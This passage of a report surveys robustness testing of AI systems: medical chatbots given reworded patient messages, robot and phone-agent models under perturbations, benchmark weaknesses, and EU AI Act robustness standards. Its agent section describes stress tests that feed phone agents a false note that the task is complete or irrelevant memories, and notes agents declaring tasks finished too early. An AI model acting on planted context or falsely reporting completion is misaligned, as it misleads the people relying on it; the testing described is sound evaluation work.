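The doctors' figures are close to zero partly by design, because the researchers had removed the cases where the doctors' majority answer changed. The differences between models are more informative. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but its accuracy fell the least, so accuracy on those cases was a poor guide to robustness, as it was with the tissue models.

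The direction of the errors also differed from the earlier study. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the edits often made this worse. The two studies used different models and different reference answers, and either difference could explain the reversal. A tester should count missed care and unnecessary care separately and not assume that an edit will always shift a model's errors in the same direction.

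Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models on reworded questions and found that specialised medical models were sometimes more robust than general ones and sometimes less. The models' confidence was only weakly related to how stable their answers were.

In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues report a different weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a somewhat newer commercial model. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when they added the kind of context a document search might supply. Many clinical tools retrieve documents and pass them to the model, so tests of these tools need to include misleading or outdated documents. None of these results shows how today's leading models respond to typing errors or tone.

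### Does the edit preserve the meaning?

A tester can count a changed answer as an error only if they know the answer should have stayed the same. Software can use a formula to check whether the instalment on an altered loan application matches its interest rate, but there is no such formula for checking whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A common shortcut is to compare embeddings of the original and edited sentences. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. They instead use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and keep an edit only if each version follows from the other. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" pass this check, but "severe chest pain" and "chest pain" fail because chest pain isn't always severe. Another language model then reviews the edits, and a clinical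 expert audits them.

Such a strict rule can exclude the changes that matter most in practice. One of the edits in *The Medium is the Message* turns "I've developed a rash" into "I think I've developed a rash". The second sentence does not imply the first, so the edit would fail the check. But anxious patients write this way, and a doctor would probably want to see the rash in either case.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to wording, uses a looser criterion. An edit is acceptable if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. This criterion fits the purpose of the test better, but someone has to know the expected answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* relied on doctors for this, and acknowledges that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two messages are clinically equivalent. For example, both might call for a visit, but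 one today and the other next week.

Changing a patient's gender may change the correct answer to a medical question, even when the illness affects both sexes. *The Medium is the Message* includes a message from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. Some scores that doctors use to estimate stroke risk from an irregular heartbeat count being female as a risk factor, so the correct advice might be different for a man.

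A test should therefore state the expected behaviour for every edit. CheckList, an older framework for testing language software, distinguishes invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, from directional tests, in which it should change in a stated way. For a patient's chatbot, the list might include:

| Edit | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| "diabetes" becomes "diabetees" | same advice |
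| Chest pain began "an hour ago" instead of "a year ago" | more urgent advice |
| A patient who asks about ibuprofen adds "I take warfarin" | warning about bleeding |
| The patient's age is missing, and the dose depends on it | request for the age |
| "I have a rash" becomes "I think I have a rash" | for doctors to decide before the test |

Both kinds of test are necessary, because a chatbot that answered every message with "see a doctor" would pass all the invariance tests but fail to distinguish an emergency from a minor complaint.

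### When the same question gets two answers

A language model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same message can produce different advice on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word.

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions twice and 60 answers change. The tester then adds typing errors to the questions, asks again and finds that 90 answers differ from the first run. Only about 30 of these changes, or 3 percentage points, can be attributed to the typing errors. Without the repeated run, the tester would have attributed all 9 points to them.

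This subtraction is only a rough guide. Suppose the model recommends a visit with probability p for the original message and q for the edited one. The difference between the two rates of change is then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − 2p(1 − p) = (p − q)(2p − 1).

If the model recommends a visit in 60% of runs on the original message and 90% of runs on the edited one, two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, but a run of the original and a run of the edited message disagree only 42% of the time. Subtracting the first disagreement rate from the second gives −6 points, although the edit made the model 30 points more likely to recommend a visit. The subtraction is misleading because the edit also made the model more consistent. A tester can avoid this problem by running both versions several times and comparing how often each leads to a recommended visit.

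Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but makes small effects harder to interpret, because a single extra space may reverse a model's choice when it is almost evenly split between two answers. *The Medium is the Message* includes a check at temperature zero, but its results are unclear because the text assumes that no answers change without an edit, while the table gives a baseline of 24%. Extra spaces changed 24.6% of the answers about managing at home, which is either a large effect or almost none, depending on which baseline is right.

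### How many repetitions are enough?

The size of the test depends on what the tester wants to find out. To estimate an average effect, the number of different questions matters more than the number of runs per question. If the change rates are 6% and 9% and are treated as independent, a tester needs about 600 questions for a 95% margin of error of 3 points on the difference, and about 5,300 for a margin of 1 point. Ten rewordings of one patient's message do not count as ten questions, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

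Testers need many more runs to judge a single message. If a model recommends a visit 80% of the time, three runs will all agree 52% of the time, and the advice will look stable. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 10 runs, the tester needs 29 runs, or 299 if the answer occurs once in 100.

A sound test could therefore run each version of several hundred to several thousand questions at least twice, and run the few messages on which bad advice could be fatal at least 30 times each. Reporting only the majority answer would hide part of the risk. *Sense and Sensitivity* took the majority answer from three runs. With that method, a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time would have a correct majority about 90% of the time, but a patient who asks once would still face a 20% risk of a wrong answer.

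### Who should test?

The developer knows more than anyone else about the training data, can test the model on a large scale before release, and can change the training if the model fails. But the developer cannot foresee every use, and a general test does not include a particular hospital's patients, instructions to the model or document search.

The organisation that deploys the model knows these details. It is also better placed to set the threshold, which Tamponi and colleagues note depends on the deployment context. The deployer therefore has to test the complete system, even if the developer has published good results for the model. Ness and colleagues likewise warn against using MedFuzz to prove a model safe for a particular clinical use, and say it cannot replace evaluation in the clinic.

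One practical way to divide the testing is for the developer to test common changes, such as typing errors, tone, dialect and order, and publish the results for each along with the run-to-run variation. The deployer would then collect real messages, ask its own clinicians what the advice should be, and test the changes its users are most likely to make. Both need to pay particular attention to dialect, because neither study by Gourabathina and colleagues included it among its edits.

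The main objection is cost. *Sense and Sensitivity* needed 7,356 judgements from doctors, which a small clinic could not afford. Clinics with similar patients could share a set of messages and reference answers, or require the company that sells them the chatbot to run the test. Each clinic would still need to check a smaller sample of its own messages, since its patients may write differently.

Deployers also need to know when the model changes. Many use a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can replace it without any change to the clinic's software. The clinic's earlier test results would then apply to a model it no longer uses. Its contract should require the developer to give advance notice and keep the old version available until the clinic has repeated its tests.

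## Controlling robots and computers from images and instructions

Testing a robot, unlike testing a chatbot, has to continue past the model's output, because commands can still go wrong on their way to the motors. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and computes a short series of movements for a robot arm. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the model computes the next movements. Many VLA models also use proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joint angles and gripper position.

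Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 perturbations to seven publicly available VLA models. These are some of the settings:

| Stage | Perturbation | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Something blocks part of the view | 10% of the image | 40% |
| Instruction | Irrelevant clauses | 1 | 3 |
| Internal state | Random error in the gripper's reported position | 1 cm | 5 cm |
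| Action | The arm misses some commands | 5% | 20% |
| Communication | Commands arrive late | 1 step | 5 steps |
| Surroundings | Extra objects on the scene | 1 | 5 |

Of the 22 perturbations, ten change the images, four change the instruction, three change the proprioception, three change the commands (including the delay) and two change the surroundings. The researchers used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. They ran every task under every perturbation at three severities, with five random seeds, and compared the resulting 13,200 perturbed runs per model with 200 clean runs.

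| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Retained success is success under perturbation divided by success on clean runs. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA did equally well on clean runs but differed by almost 8 points under perturbation.

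Some models fail almost completely under particular errors, which the averages don't show. A single irrelevant clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, while five of the other models retained at least 60% of theirs. The mildest motion blur cut UniVLA's success to 4%. With the strongest error in the gripper's reported position and angle, π0.5 completed 31.0% of tasks, but it completed 70.5% when it received no proprioception. TBD-VLA did better with the faulty readings (32.5%) than with none (0.5%). A tester therefore has to know the model to judge whether a faulty sensor is worse than a missing one.

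Some of the losses at the mildest settings are suspiciously large. Image compression that a person would barely notice cut π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5%, and a slight change in brightness cut it to 74.0%. One extra object cut it to 75.5%, but five extra objects cut it only to 93.0%. As with the edited medical messages, the software that applies the changes may have caused part of these losses.

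### How weights change the winner

Chen and colleagues weight every type of perturbation equally to make the comparison transparent and reproducible. They acknowledge that priorities may differ between a deployment with frequent communication delays and one with poor visibility.

Weighting all 22 types equally is still a choice about how much each group counts. Ten of the types concern images, so images make up 45% of the score, while the surroundings make up only 9%. Blur counts twice because two of the types are blur. Giving each of the five groups equal weight would not change the order of the seven models, but other weights could.

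Suppose two robots have the same clean success and retain these percentages of it:

| | Visual changes | Delay | Equal weights | 80% visual, 20% delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| Robot B | 70 | 68 | 69 | 69.6 |

With equal weights, B leads by 4 points. If visual changes make up 80% of the perturbations the robot will meet, A leads by more than 10. In general, if visual changes have weight w, the score is

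score = w × visual result + (1 − w) × delay result,

and A leads whenever w is above about 58%.

The same reversal occurs in the real results. π0.5 has the highest overall success rate, but TBD-VLA does better under image changes (60.9% versus 56.2%). TBD-VLA ranks first overall if image changes make up more than about 68% of the total weight and the other types share the rest equally.

The weights can also be changed to reflect how much harm each kind of failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose both robots complete every clean task, and 100 tasks include 80 with visual changes and 20 with delay. A fails 8 times under visual changes and 12 times under delay, for a total of 20. B fails 24 times and about 6 times, for a total of about 30. A fails less often, but a robot that misreads an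 image may only miss the bowl, while one that receives a stop command late may hit somebody. If a failure under delay does more than about three times as much harm as one under visual changes, B is the better choice.

### Masked screens and false memories

An agent that operates a phone or computer works in a similar loop. It receives a screenshot, an instruction and a record of its earlier actions, then clicks, swipes or types. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested the robustness of 22 such agents on 1,000 Android phone screenshots, each with a known correct action.

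Five of the ten perturbations affect the screenshot. One blacks out parts of the screen other than the correct target, one zooms in, and three add noise at different strengths. The other five affect the text: a false note that the task is already complete, a shuffled record of the agent's own actions, a shuffled list of steps for the task, irrelevant memories, and a list of steps for a different task.

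The false completion note cut the success rate of the agent Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.8% to 34.9%, while the strongest noise cut it only to 58.5%. This agent ranked last of the 22 for overall robustness but 11th for visual robustness. For a company whose agent keeps no memory and looks up no instructions, the visual result is much more relevant than the overall one.

The shuffled list of steps improved the results of 21 of the 22 agents. The list apparently still named the right steps, so it served as a hint. Averaging its results with those from the other perturbations lets these gains offset real losses.

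### When retained success flatters a weak model

Wu and colleagues rank robustness by the relative fall in success, which amounts to ranking by retained success. Qwen3-VL-2B came second for robustness, although it came 21st for completing whole tasks. UI-Venus-1.5-8B came only tenth for robustness:

| Agent | Normal success | Average under ten perturbations | Retained | Retained without the shuffled steps |
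|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.0% | 41.3% | 98% | 94% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 68.4% | 66.2% | 97% | 96% |

The agent in second place chose the wrong action more often than the right one, with or without perturbations. Leaving out the shuffled steps would also reverse the ranking of these two agents.

A weak model can retain a large share of its success because it succeeds mainly on easy cases, which leave more room for error, and the cases it already fails cannot lower its score further. A deployer therefore needs the clean and perturbed success rates as well as their ratio. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a similar ratio but caps it at 1, so an improvement does not count as extra robustness. If the cap were applied to each perturbation separately, a perturbation that gives the model a hint also could not offset losses under other perturbations.

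A model can also look robust because it ignores the input that the tester changes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.6 points, compared with 59.9 points for changing the arm's starting position. When they removed the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

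Robots therefore also need directional tests, with instructions that should change what they do. This result seems to conflict with LIBERO-MOR, where OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely after one irrelevant clause was added. But the two studies used different instructions and may have used different versions of the model. A model that makes little use of an instruction's meaning could also still fail when the instruction's format is unfamiliar.

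### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent takes the right action with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ.

If the per-step success rate p falls from 98% to 95%, the success rate on a 20-step task falls from about 67% to 36%.

In OS-SPEAR's separate test of performance, tasks had 9.5 steps on average. The best agent, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, got 84.1% of steps right but completed only 25.7% of tasks. The formula predicts about 19%, but some difference is expected because tasks vary in length and mistakes tend to cluster in the hard ones. Where the mistakes fall can matter more than how many there are. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got 63.0% of steps right and completed 11.3% of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B got only 53.1% of steps right but completed 11.9% of tasks. Wu and colleagues found that agents like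 OS-Atlas-Pro-7B tend to fail at critical steps, for example by declaring the task finished too early.

Their robustness test uses single screenshots, so it cannot measure this accumulation. The deployer also needs results from complete tasks, just as the steering networks were tested on recordings and then on the road. LIBERO-MOR provides such results for robots.

Like a car's steering error, a robot's mistake also changes the next image. If the arm knocks the bowl aside, the model may face a scene unlike any in its training demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose the robot goes off course with a small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers. The expected number of steps spent off course is then roughly

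εT² ÷ 2,

so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. If the robot always recovers within a few steps, doubling the length only doubles it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, use this quadratic growth to explain why the VLA models they tested were more fragile to changes in their actions than to changes at any other stage.

The models in LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, retained more of their success under action changes (61% on average) than under image changes (55%). Different perturbations may explain part of the disagreement. One of Guo and colleagues' tests, which LIBERO-MOR lacks, adds a constant bias to every movement, and it cut the success rate of the model π0 from 96.0% to 23.0%. Constant errors add up, while random errors partly cancel. If nothing corrected the arm, 100 movements with a constant error of 1 mm each would leave it 100 mm from its target, compared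 with about 10 mm for random errors of the same typical size.

Longer tasks remain difficult for the newest general-purpose systems. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), seven AI agents controlled a simulated robot directly, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 45.0 out of 100. It identified objects well and did well on easy, short tasks, but it was less reliable on long ones. Its remaining failures increasingly came from one stage of a task interfering with another.

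### A common benchmark or one fitted to the deployment?

A fixed benchmark lets a buyer compare models under the same conditions and makes it harder for a developer to weight the tests in its own model's favor. Robot A's maker, for example, would have an obvious reason to give visual changes 80% of the weight, whatever the buyer's building was like.

Developers can tune their models to a fixed test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They trained a small network that could not read instructions and instead received a code for each task. It completed between 92.4% and 100% of runs in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and in three of the groups it was within one percentage point of the best published result. A high score on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence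 that a robot understands instructions. When they moved the blocks in another benchmark, CALVIN, to new starting positions within the range used in training, the average number of tasks that the model X-VLA completed, out of five, fell from 4.17 to 3.14.

Benchmarks built on the same tasks can define the overall score differently. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measures changes to the instruction separately from its robustness average, while LIBERO-MOR includes them in its own, so a buyer cannot compare the two averages directly.

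A test fitted to the deployment can use the buyer's own objects, lighting and network, and can reveal weaknesses that clean trials miss. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 on a real robot arm with 25 demonstrations of a task, it succeeded in every clean trial but in only 37.5% of trials with perturbations. With 100 demonstrations, it succeeded in 65.0% of the trials with perturbations. Such tests are slow and can damage the equipment. The researchers left out external forces for this reason and ran only ten trials per task for each group of perturbations. A buyer who ran so few trials could easily mistake run-to-run variation for a difference between two robots.

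Using both is probably best. Developers could run the common benchmark and publish the results for each perturbation and severity. A deployer could then estimate from its own records how often each condition occurs, set the weights before looking at the scores, and run local tests only for conditions that are dangerous or missing from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend reading the separate results alongside the total.

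To do this, the deployer needs severities in physical units, such as a delay in milliseconds instead of steps. The deployer also needs to know how the robot failed. LIBERO-MOR records only whether the robot completed the task, so a harmless pause and a violent collision can count the same. *BOT-Scale* (2026) reports that another benchmark, RoboEval, adds measures of efficiency, coordination and safety.

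Jiang and colleagues also ask developers to publish the outcome of every run. Suppose two robots attempt the same 500 runs and one completes 10 more than the other. If it succeeded in 10 runs where the other failed, and never failed where the other succeeded, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. If it succeeded in 60 runs where the other failed, and failed in 50 where the other succeeded, a lead at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The averages are the same in both cases, so a buyer needs the individual outcomes to tell which lead to trust.

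Reweighting cannot predict what happens when conditions occur together, because each run in LIBERO-MOR has only one perturbation.

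## Writing European standards for robustness

Researchers chose most of the tests in the previous sections to answer their own questions, but companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union (EU) will have to choose tests that satisfy the AI Act of 2024. A high-risk system is one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

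### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act sets out the robustness requirement, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reprints in a guide for providers (AESIA, 2025). A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans can help meet this requirement. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

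The article doesn't specify any perturbation, metric or threshold. Its two phrases, "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", also set different standards. Suppose a tuberculosis detector loses 2 percentage points of sensitivity at new hospitals, and doubling the training data would reduce the loss to 1.5. The provider could argue that the system's robustness is appropriate, but not that the system is as resilient as possible.

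The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from standards bodies, assesses and then cites in the Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Other providers have to show compliance in another way.

The Commission adopted standards request M/593 in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The request covers ten subjects, including robustness. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it is for standards that address risks common to AI systems in general and, where relevant, for specifications for particular domains and uses. The standards must include concrete, verifiable testing procedures. Where they cannot cover every purpose, they should at least offer providers a range of technical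 options and explain how to apply them.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already need outside approval, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

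### Accidents and attacks

The Act treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an analysis of the law and the technical literature, explains that robustness covers unintentional causes of poor performance and cybersecurity covers intentional ones. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

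The two disease detectors that Tamponi and colleagues compare therefore provide evidence for different paragraphs of the Act. The tuberculosis network's results on American X-rays concern robustness, and the kidney network's results under attack concern cybersecurity. A provider of either system would have to address both paragraphs, so it could not simply choose one kind of test over the other.

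The cause of a change determines which paragraph covers it, whatever method the tester uses to find it. Yajnik and colleagues searched for the most damaging tissue stain with the same mathematics as an attack, but a laboratory that produces such a stain means no harm, so the result belongs under robustness. A sticker on a traffic sign could come under either paragraph, depending on whether the person who put it there meant to mislead the system. The provider can use the same test images for both cases, but may need a stricter threshold for attacks, because an attacker will look for the worst position and use it again.

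Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a loan applicant who hides a debt wants to change the system's output, but may not count as an unauthorised third party because they are entitled to apply.

The European standards bodies have addressed robustness and cybersecurity separately. Draft standard prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers cybersecurity and supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026. Under the draft, providers identify the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks before selecting protective measures. Identifying these first should help to meet Gilmer and colleagues' objection that researchers test against attackers who don't exist.

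Its clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can change the result considerably. In the kidney study, PGD, which uses the network's weights, succeeded at least twice as often as an attack that used only the network's outputs.

### Inside the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of the methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods. Tamponi and colleagues at one point describe Part 1 as a harmonised standard, but its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is only a technical report. The JRC notes that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

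ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, gives more instructions for choosing and running tests. The British Standards Institution (2026) issued it for comment in February 2026, and the comment period at SFS, its Finnish counterpart, ended on 6 April. The final text may differ from the draft, so a provider should check for a newer version. Even a published international standard would give no presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

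The draft follows a system through its life. The table combines its requirements and recommendations:

| Stage | What the draft asks for | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Derive perturbations from the domain of use, describe their type and intensity, and justify the thresholds | Which perturbations, how strong, and how much loss to accept |
| Design | Describe the data, add newly found risks and set any missing thresholds | How to describe the data |
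| Validation | Test perturbations separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations | Which combinations are meaningful |
| Deployment | Check the effect of new hardware, software or numerical precision | Which changes might matter |
| Operation | Collect representative data regularly and retest against the same thresholds | How often, based on the risk |
| Continued learning | Test on both the new and the earlier data | How often, based on the risk |
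| Retirement | Record a final assessment | How detailed to make it |

A provider who follows these steps still has to know the use case well. For a traffic-sign recogniser, low sun and a wet lens are a meaningful combination because they occur together after rain, but a provider would need some knowledge of driving to arrive at that pair from the draft.

Other rules are useful without any such knowledge. For example, one rule requires each part of the domain to meet its own threshold. Suppose a recogniser reads 96% of signs correctly by day and 70% at night, and a car passes 90% of its signs by day. The overall accuracy is 93.4%, which would satisfy a minimum of 90%, but the night accuracy would not. The provider could still hide a weakness by defining the parts badly, so the draft requires the provider to justify how it divides the domain.

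The draft also requires that, if a tester compares two separate datasets, the main difference between them is the one under test. The tuberculosis study would not meet this condition, because too much else differed between the Shenzhen and NIH data. The tester can instead use pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same sentence with and without a typing error.

The provider may also need to specify what the system should do under a perturbation. Stability means the output does not change, and sensitivity concerns whether it stays within set limits. Relevance concerns which inputs influenced the output and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly, such as a robot, can end up in a particular state. According to the draft, sampling can miss sequences of actions that lead to a dangerous state. The draft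 recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the system has few possible outputs.

### Measures that can flatter a system

According to the draft, a tester can measure robustness by calculating the loss of performance or the share of test cases that fail, or by estimating the probability of a failure and comparing it with a limit. Two other methods measure how well the data separate into classes and how sharply the network's outputs curve. The draft recommends these two only for comparing networks, because neither gives an absolute result.

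One suggested measure is entropy, which is low when a network assigns nearly all its predicted probability to one answer. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, but a network that gives every tissue slide the wrong diagnosis with 99% confidence also has low entropy. A tester would therefore also need the correct answers.

The two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness proposes measuring how often the network misclassifies inputs altered by up to a fixed maximum amount, and lists FGSM and PGD as possible methods. It does not require a strong attack, so a provider could follow it by running only FGSM, which made Wang and colleagues' bowel-tissue classifier look far more robust than it was.

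Nor does the draft set a minimum number of test cases. If the threshold is a failure rate of 5%, a system passes when its measured rate is lower than that. Suppose the system's true failure rate is 7%, so it ought to fail:

| Test cases | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 49 | less than 1% |

A provider with a poor system is thus more likely to pass with a small test than with a large one. The standard could remove this advantage by requiring 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. The provider would need at least 59 independent cases if none failed, and more if any did. This rule would work equally well for X-rays, traffic signs and loans.

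The whole series applies only to neural networks. A lender with a tree-based model such as XGBoost could use many of the same methods, but the series would not cover its model.

### Where the European robustness standard stands

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing a multi-part European standard, the AI trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229), which is meant to cover robustness. Published records conflict on which part will cover it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on a European standards website, lists the same part as "Transparency".

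The most likely explanation is that the committee divided up its original plan. A record from ISS (2025), Serbia's standards body, shows Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. An earlier entry from DIN, dated May 2025, shows Part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. The records now point to five parts:

| Part | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
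| 2 | Transparency | Draft edition listed for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period until 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Listed as a separate part |
| 5 | Robustness | Project opened on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The dates for Part 1 come from CEN, those for Parts 2, 3 and 5 from DIN, and the title of Part 4 from StandICT.eu. The five subjects match, in order, items 3 to 7 of M/593 as StandICT.eu lists them. "Accuracy and robustness" is therefore probably an old title that DIN has not updated.

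AESIA's guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, so a provider who orders that document on AESIA's advice might receive one about transparency.

The committee has little time to finish the new Part 5. DIN opened the project about 16 months before the first high-risk duties take effect. Part 1 took more than 18 months to go from the end of an early comment period, in November 2024, to the formal request for comments in May 2026. At that pace, Part 5 would reach the same stage in early 2028. It may move faster, because comments on the old accuracy and robustness draft closed in January 2026, according to ISS, and the committee can presumably reuse some of that text. But the committee also has to revise and approve the standard, and the Commission has to assess it, before it can be cited.

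Providers may therefore have to design their robustness tests without a harmonised standard and turn to guidance from national authorities.

### Testing a detector of false police reports

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, is an early example of such guidance and is not legally binding. One of its examples is a system that classifies reports made at police stations as true or false. The guide correctly says that classifying a true report as false is the more serious error, because the police may then not deal with it properly. It also warns that certain words might trigger the wrong category.

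The guide then describes a test for this danger. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and takes a broad list of Spanish words. For each report, the provider makes new versions with 5% of the words changed at random, then studies how the system responds to them. The example does not give a pass mark.

This test is poorly suited to finding trigger words. In a 200-word report, it replaces 10 words. If it draws the replacements with equal probability from a list of 10,000 words, it will insert a particular trigger word in only about one version in 1,000. If the trigger already occurs once in the report, the test will replace it in one version in 20. The provider could learn much more by deliberately adding and removing suspect words while keeping the facts the same.

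Random changes also produce text that nobody would write. "He took my phone" might become "he took my Tuesday", from which the provider would learn little about real reports. If "two men" became "no men", the facts would change, and a different classification might be reasonable. Real reports vary because people make typing errors, speak a dialect, use an interpreter or tell the story out of order, and because officers summarise the same statement differently. To test the effect of different summaries, the provider could ask two officers to write up the same recorded interview, then compare the system's classifications of the two reports.

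The provider also has to separate the two kinds of error. Suppose two systems classify 1,000 true and 1,000 false reports correctly, and then the provider changes the wording:

| | True reports now dismissed | False reports now accepted | All changed classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 35 | 5 | 2% |
| System B | 5 | 35 | 2% |

A measure of overall sensitivity would rate the two systems equally. But if the police receive 10,000 reports a year, 9,500 of them true, similar variation in wording would lead system A to dismiss about 330 true reports and system B about 48. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also warns that the choice of metric can make a model look more robust.

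A threshold based on harm would limit the number of true reports dismissed because of their wording. If the police would accept at most 19 such dismissals among 9,500 true reports, the limit is 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the provider would need to test it on about 1,500 different true reports without a failure. As with patients' messages, altered versions of the same report would not count separately.

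AESIA suggests a second check, which it describes as an incomplete formal method. The provider uses word frequencies to build a function that gives the correct answer for every report in a control group. The provider then compares the system's predictions with the function's answers, both inside and outside that group. Outside the group, nobody knows whether the function is right, so agreement is weak evidence that the system is correct. Unlike the proofs for the aircraft networks, this method proves nothing about inputs the provider has not checked.

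The guide also accounts for changes in the reports over time. Officers can record the correct answer when the system makes a mistake, and the provider can use these corrections in later training. But if the police drop a true report because the system classified it as false, they may never discover the mistake. Most corrections would then come from false reports that the system had classified as true, and retraining on them could make the system more likely to classify any report as false. Article 15 requires providers to limit this kind of feedback. The police could reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of the reports that the system classifies as false.

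Another example in the guide fits its use better. A system ranks employees for promotion using data from several sources. Employees with incomplete records may be at a disadvantage, so the system alerts staff to missing information and offers an alternative ranking based on estimates of it. The perturbation, missing data, comes directly from the way the data reach the system. A provider could test this remedy by deleting fields from complete records and measuring how far each employee's rank changes.

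AESIA presents all its examples as illustrations and warns that providers may have to adapt the details to their systems. But a provider with little experience could easily copy the 5% test, because it is simple to run, precise and comes from a supervisory authority.

### Domain standards and a shared repository

To give providers more specific help, Tamponi and colleagues propose separate standards for domains such as healthcare or law enforcement. These would build on horizontal standards, which apply to all AI systems in all sectors and would still provide shared terms, general principles and minimum requirements for evidence.

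Each domain would also have a taxonomy of perturbations. It would list the changes a system might face, link them to the use case, the data and the model, explain their causes and suggest remedies. It would follow the stages of development, so that a provider could consult it before choosing the data or the model.

The European standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, along with their limitations. Providers could propose new methods and describe what worked for them. These contributions would be informative only, but the standards bodies would learn from them where the official text needed an update.

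The last element is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which providers test systems under an authority's supervision. The Act requires countries to set up general sandboxes. Tamponi and colleagues argue that different sectors need their own, at least for high-risk systems.

A law-enforcement standard could set a separate limit on how many true reports the police system may dismiss. The taxonomy could list dialects, interpreters and officers' summaries, and the repository could hold pairs of statements about the same event. In a sandbox, the system could classify new reports without influencing officers, who would investigate every report as usual.

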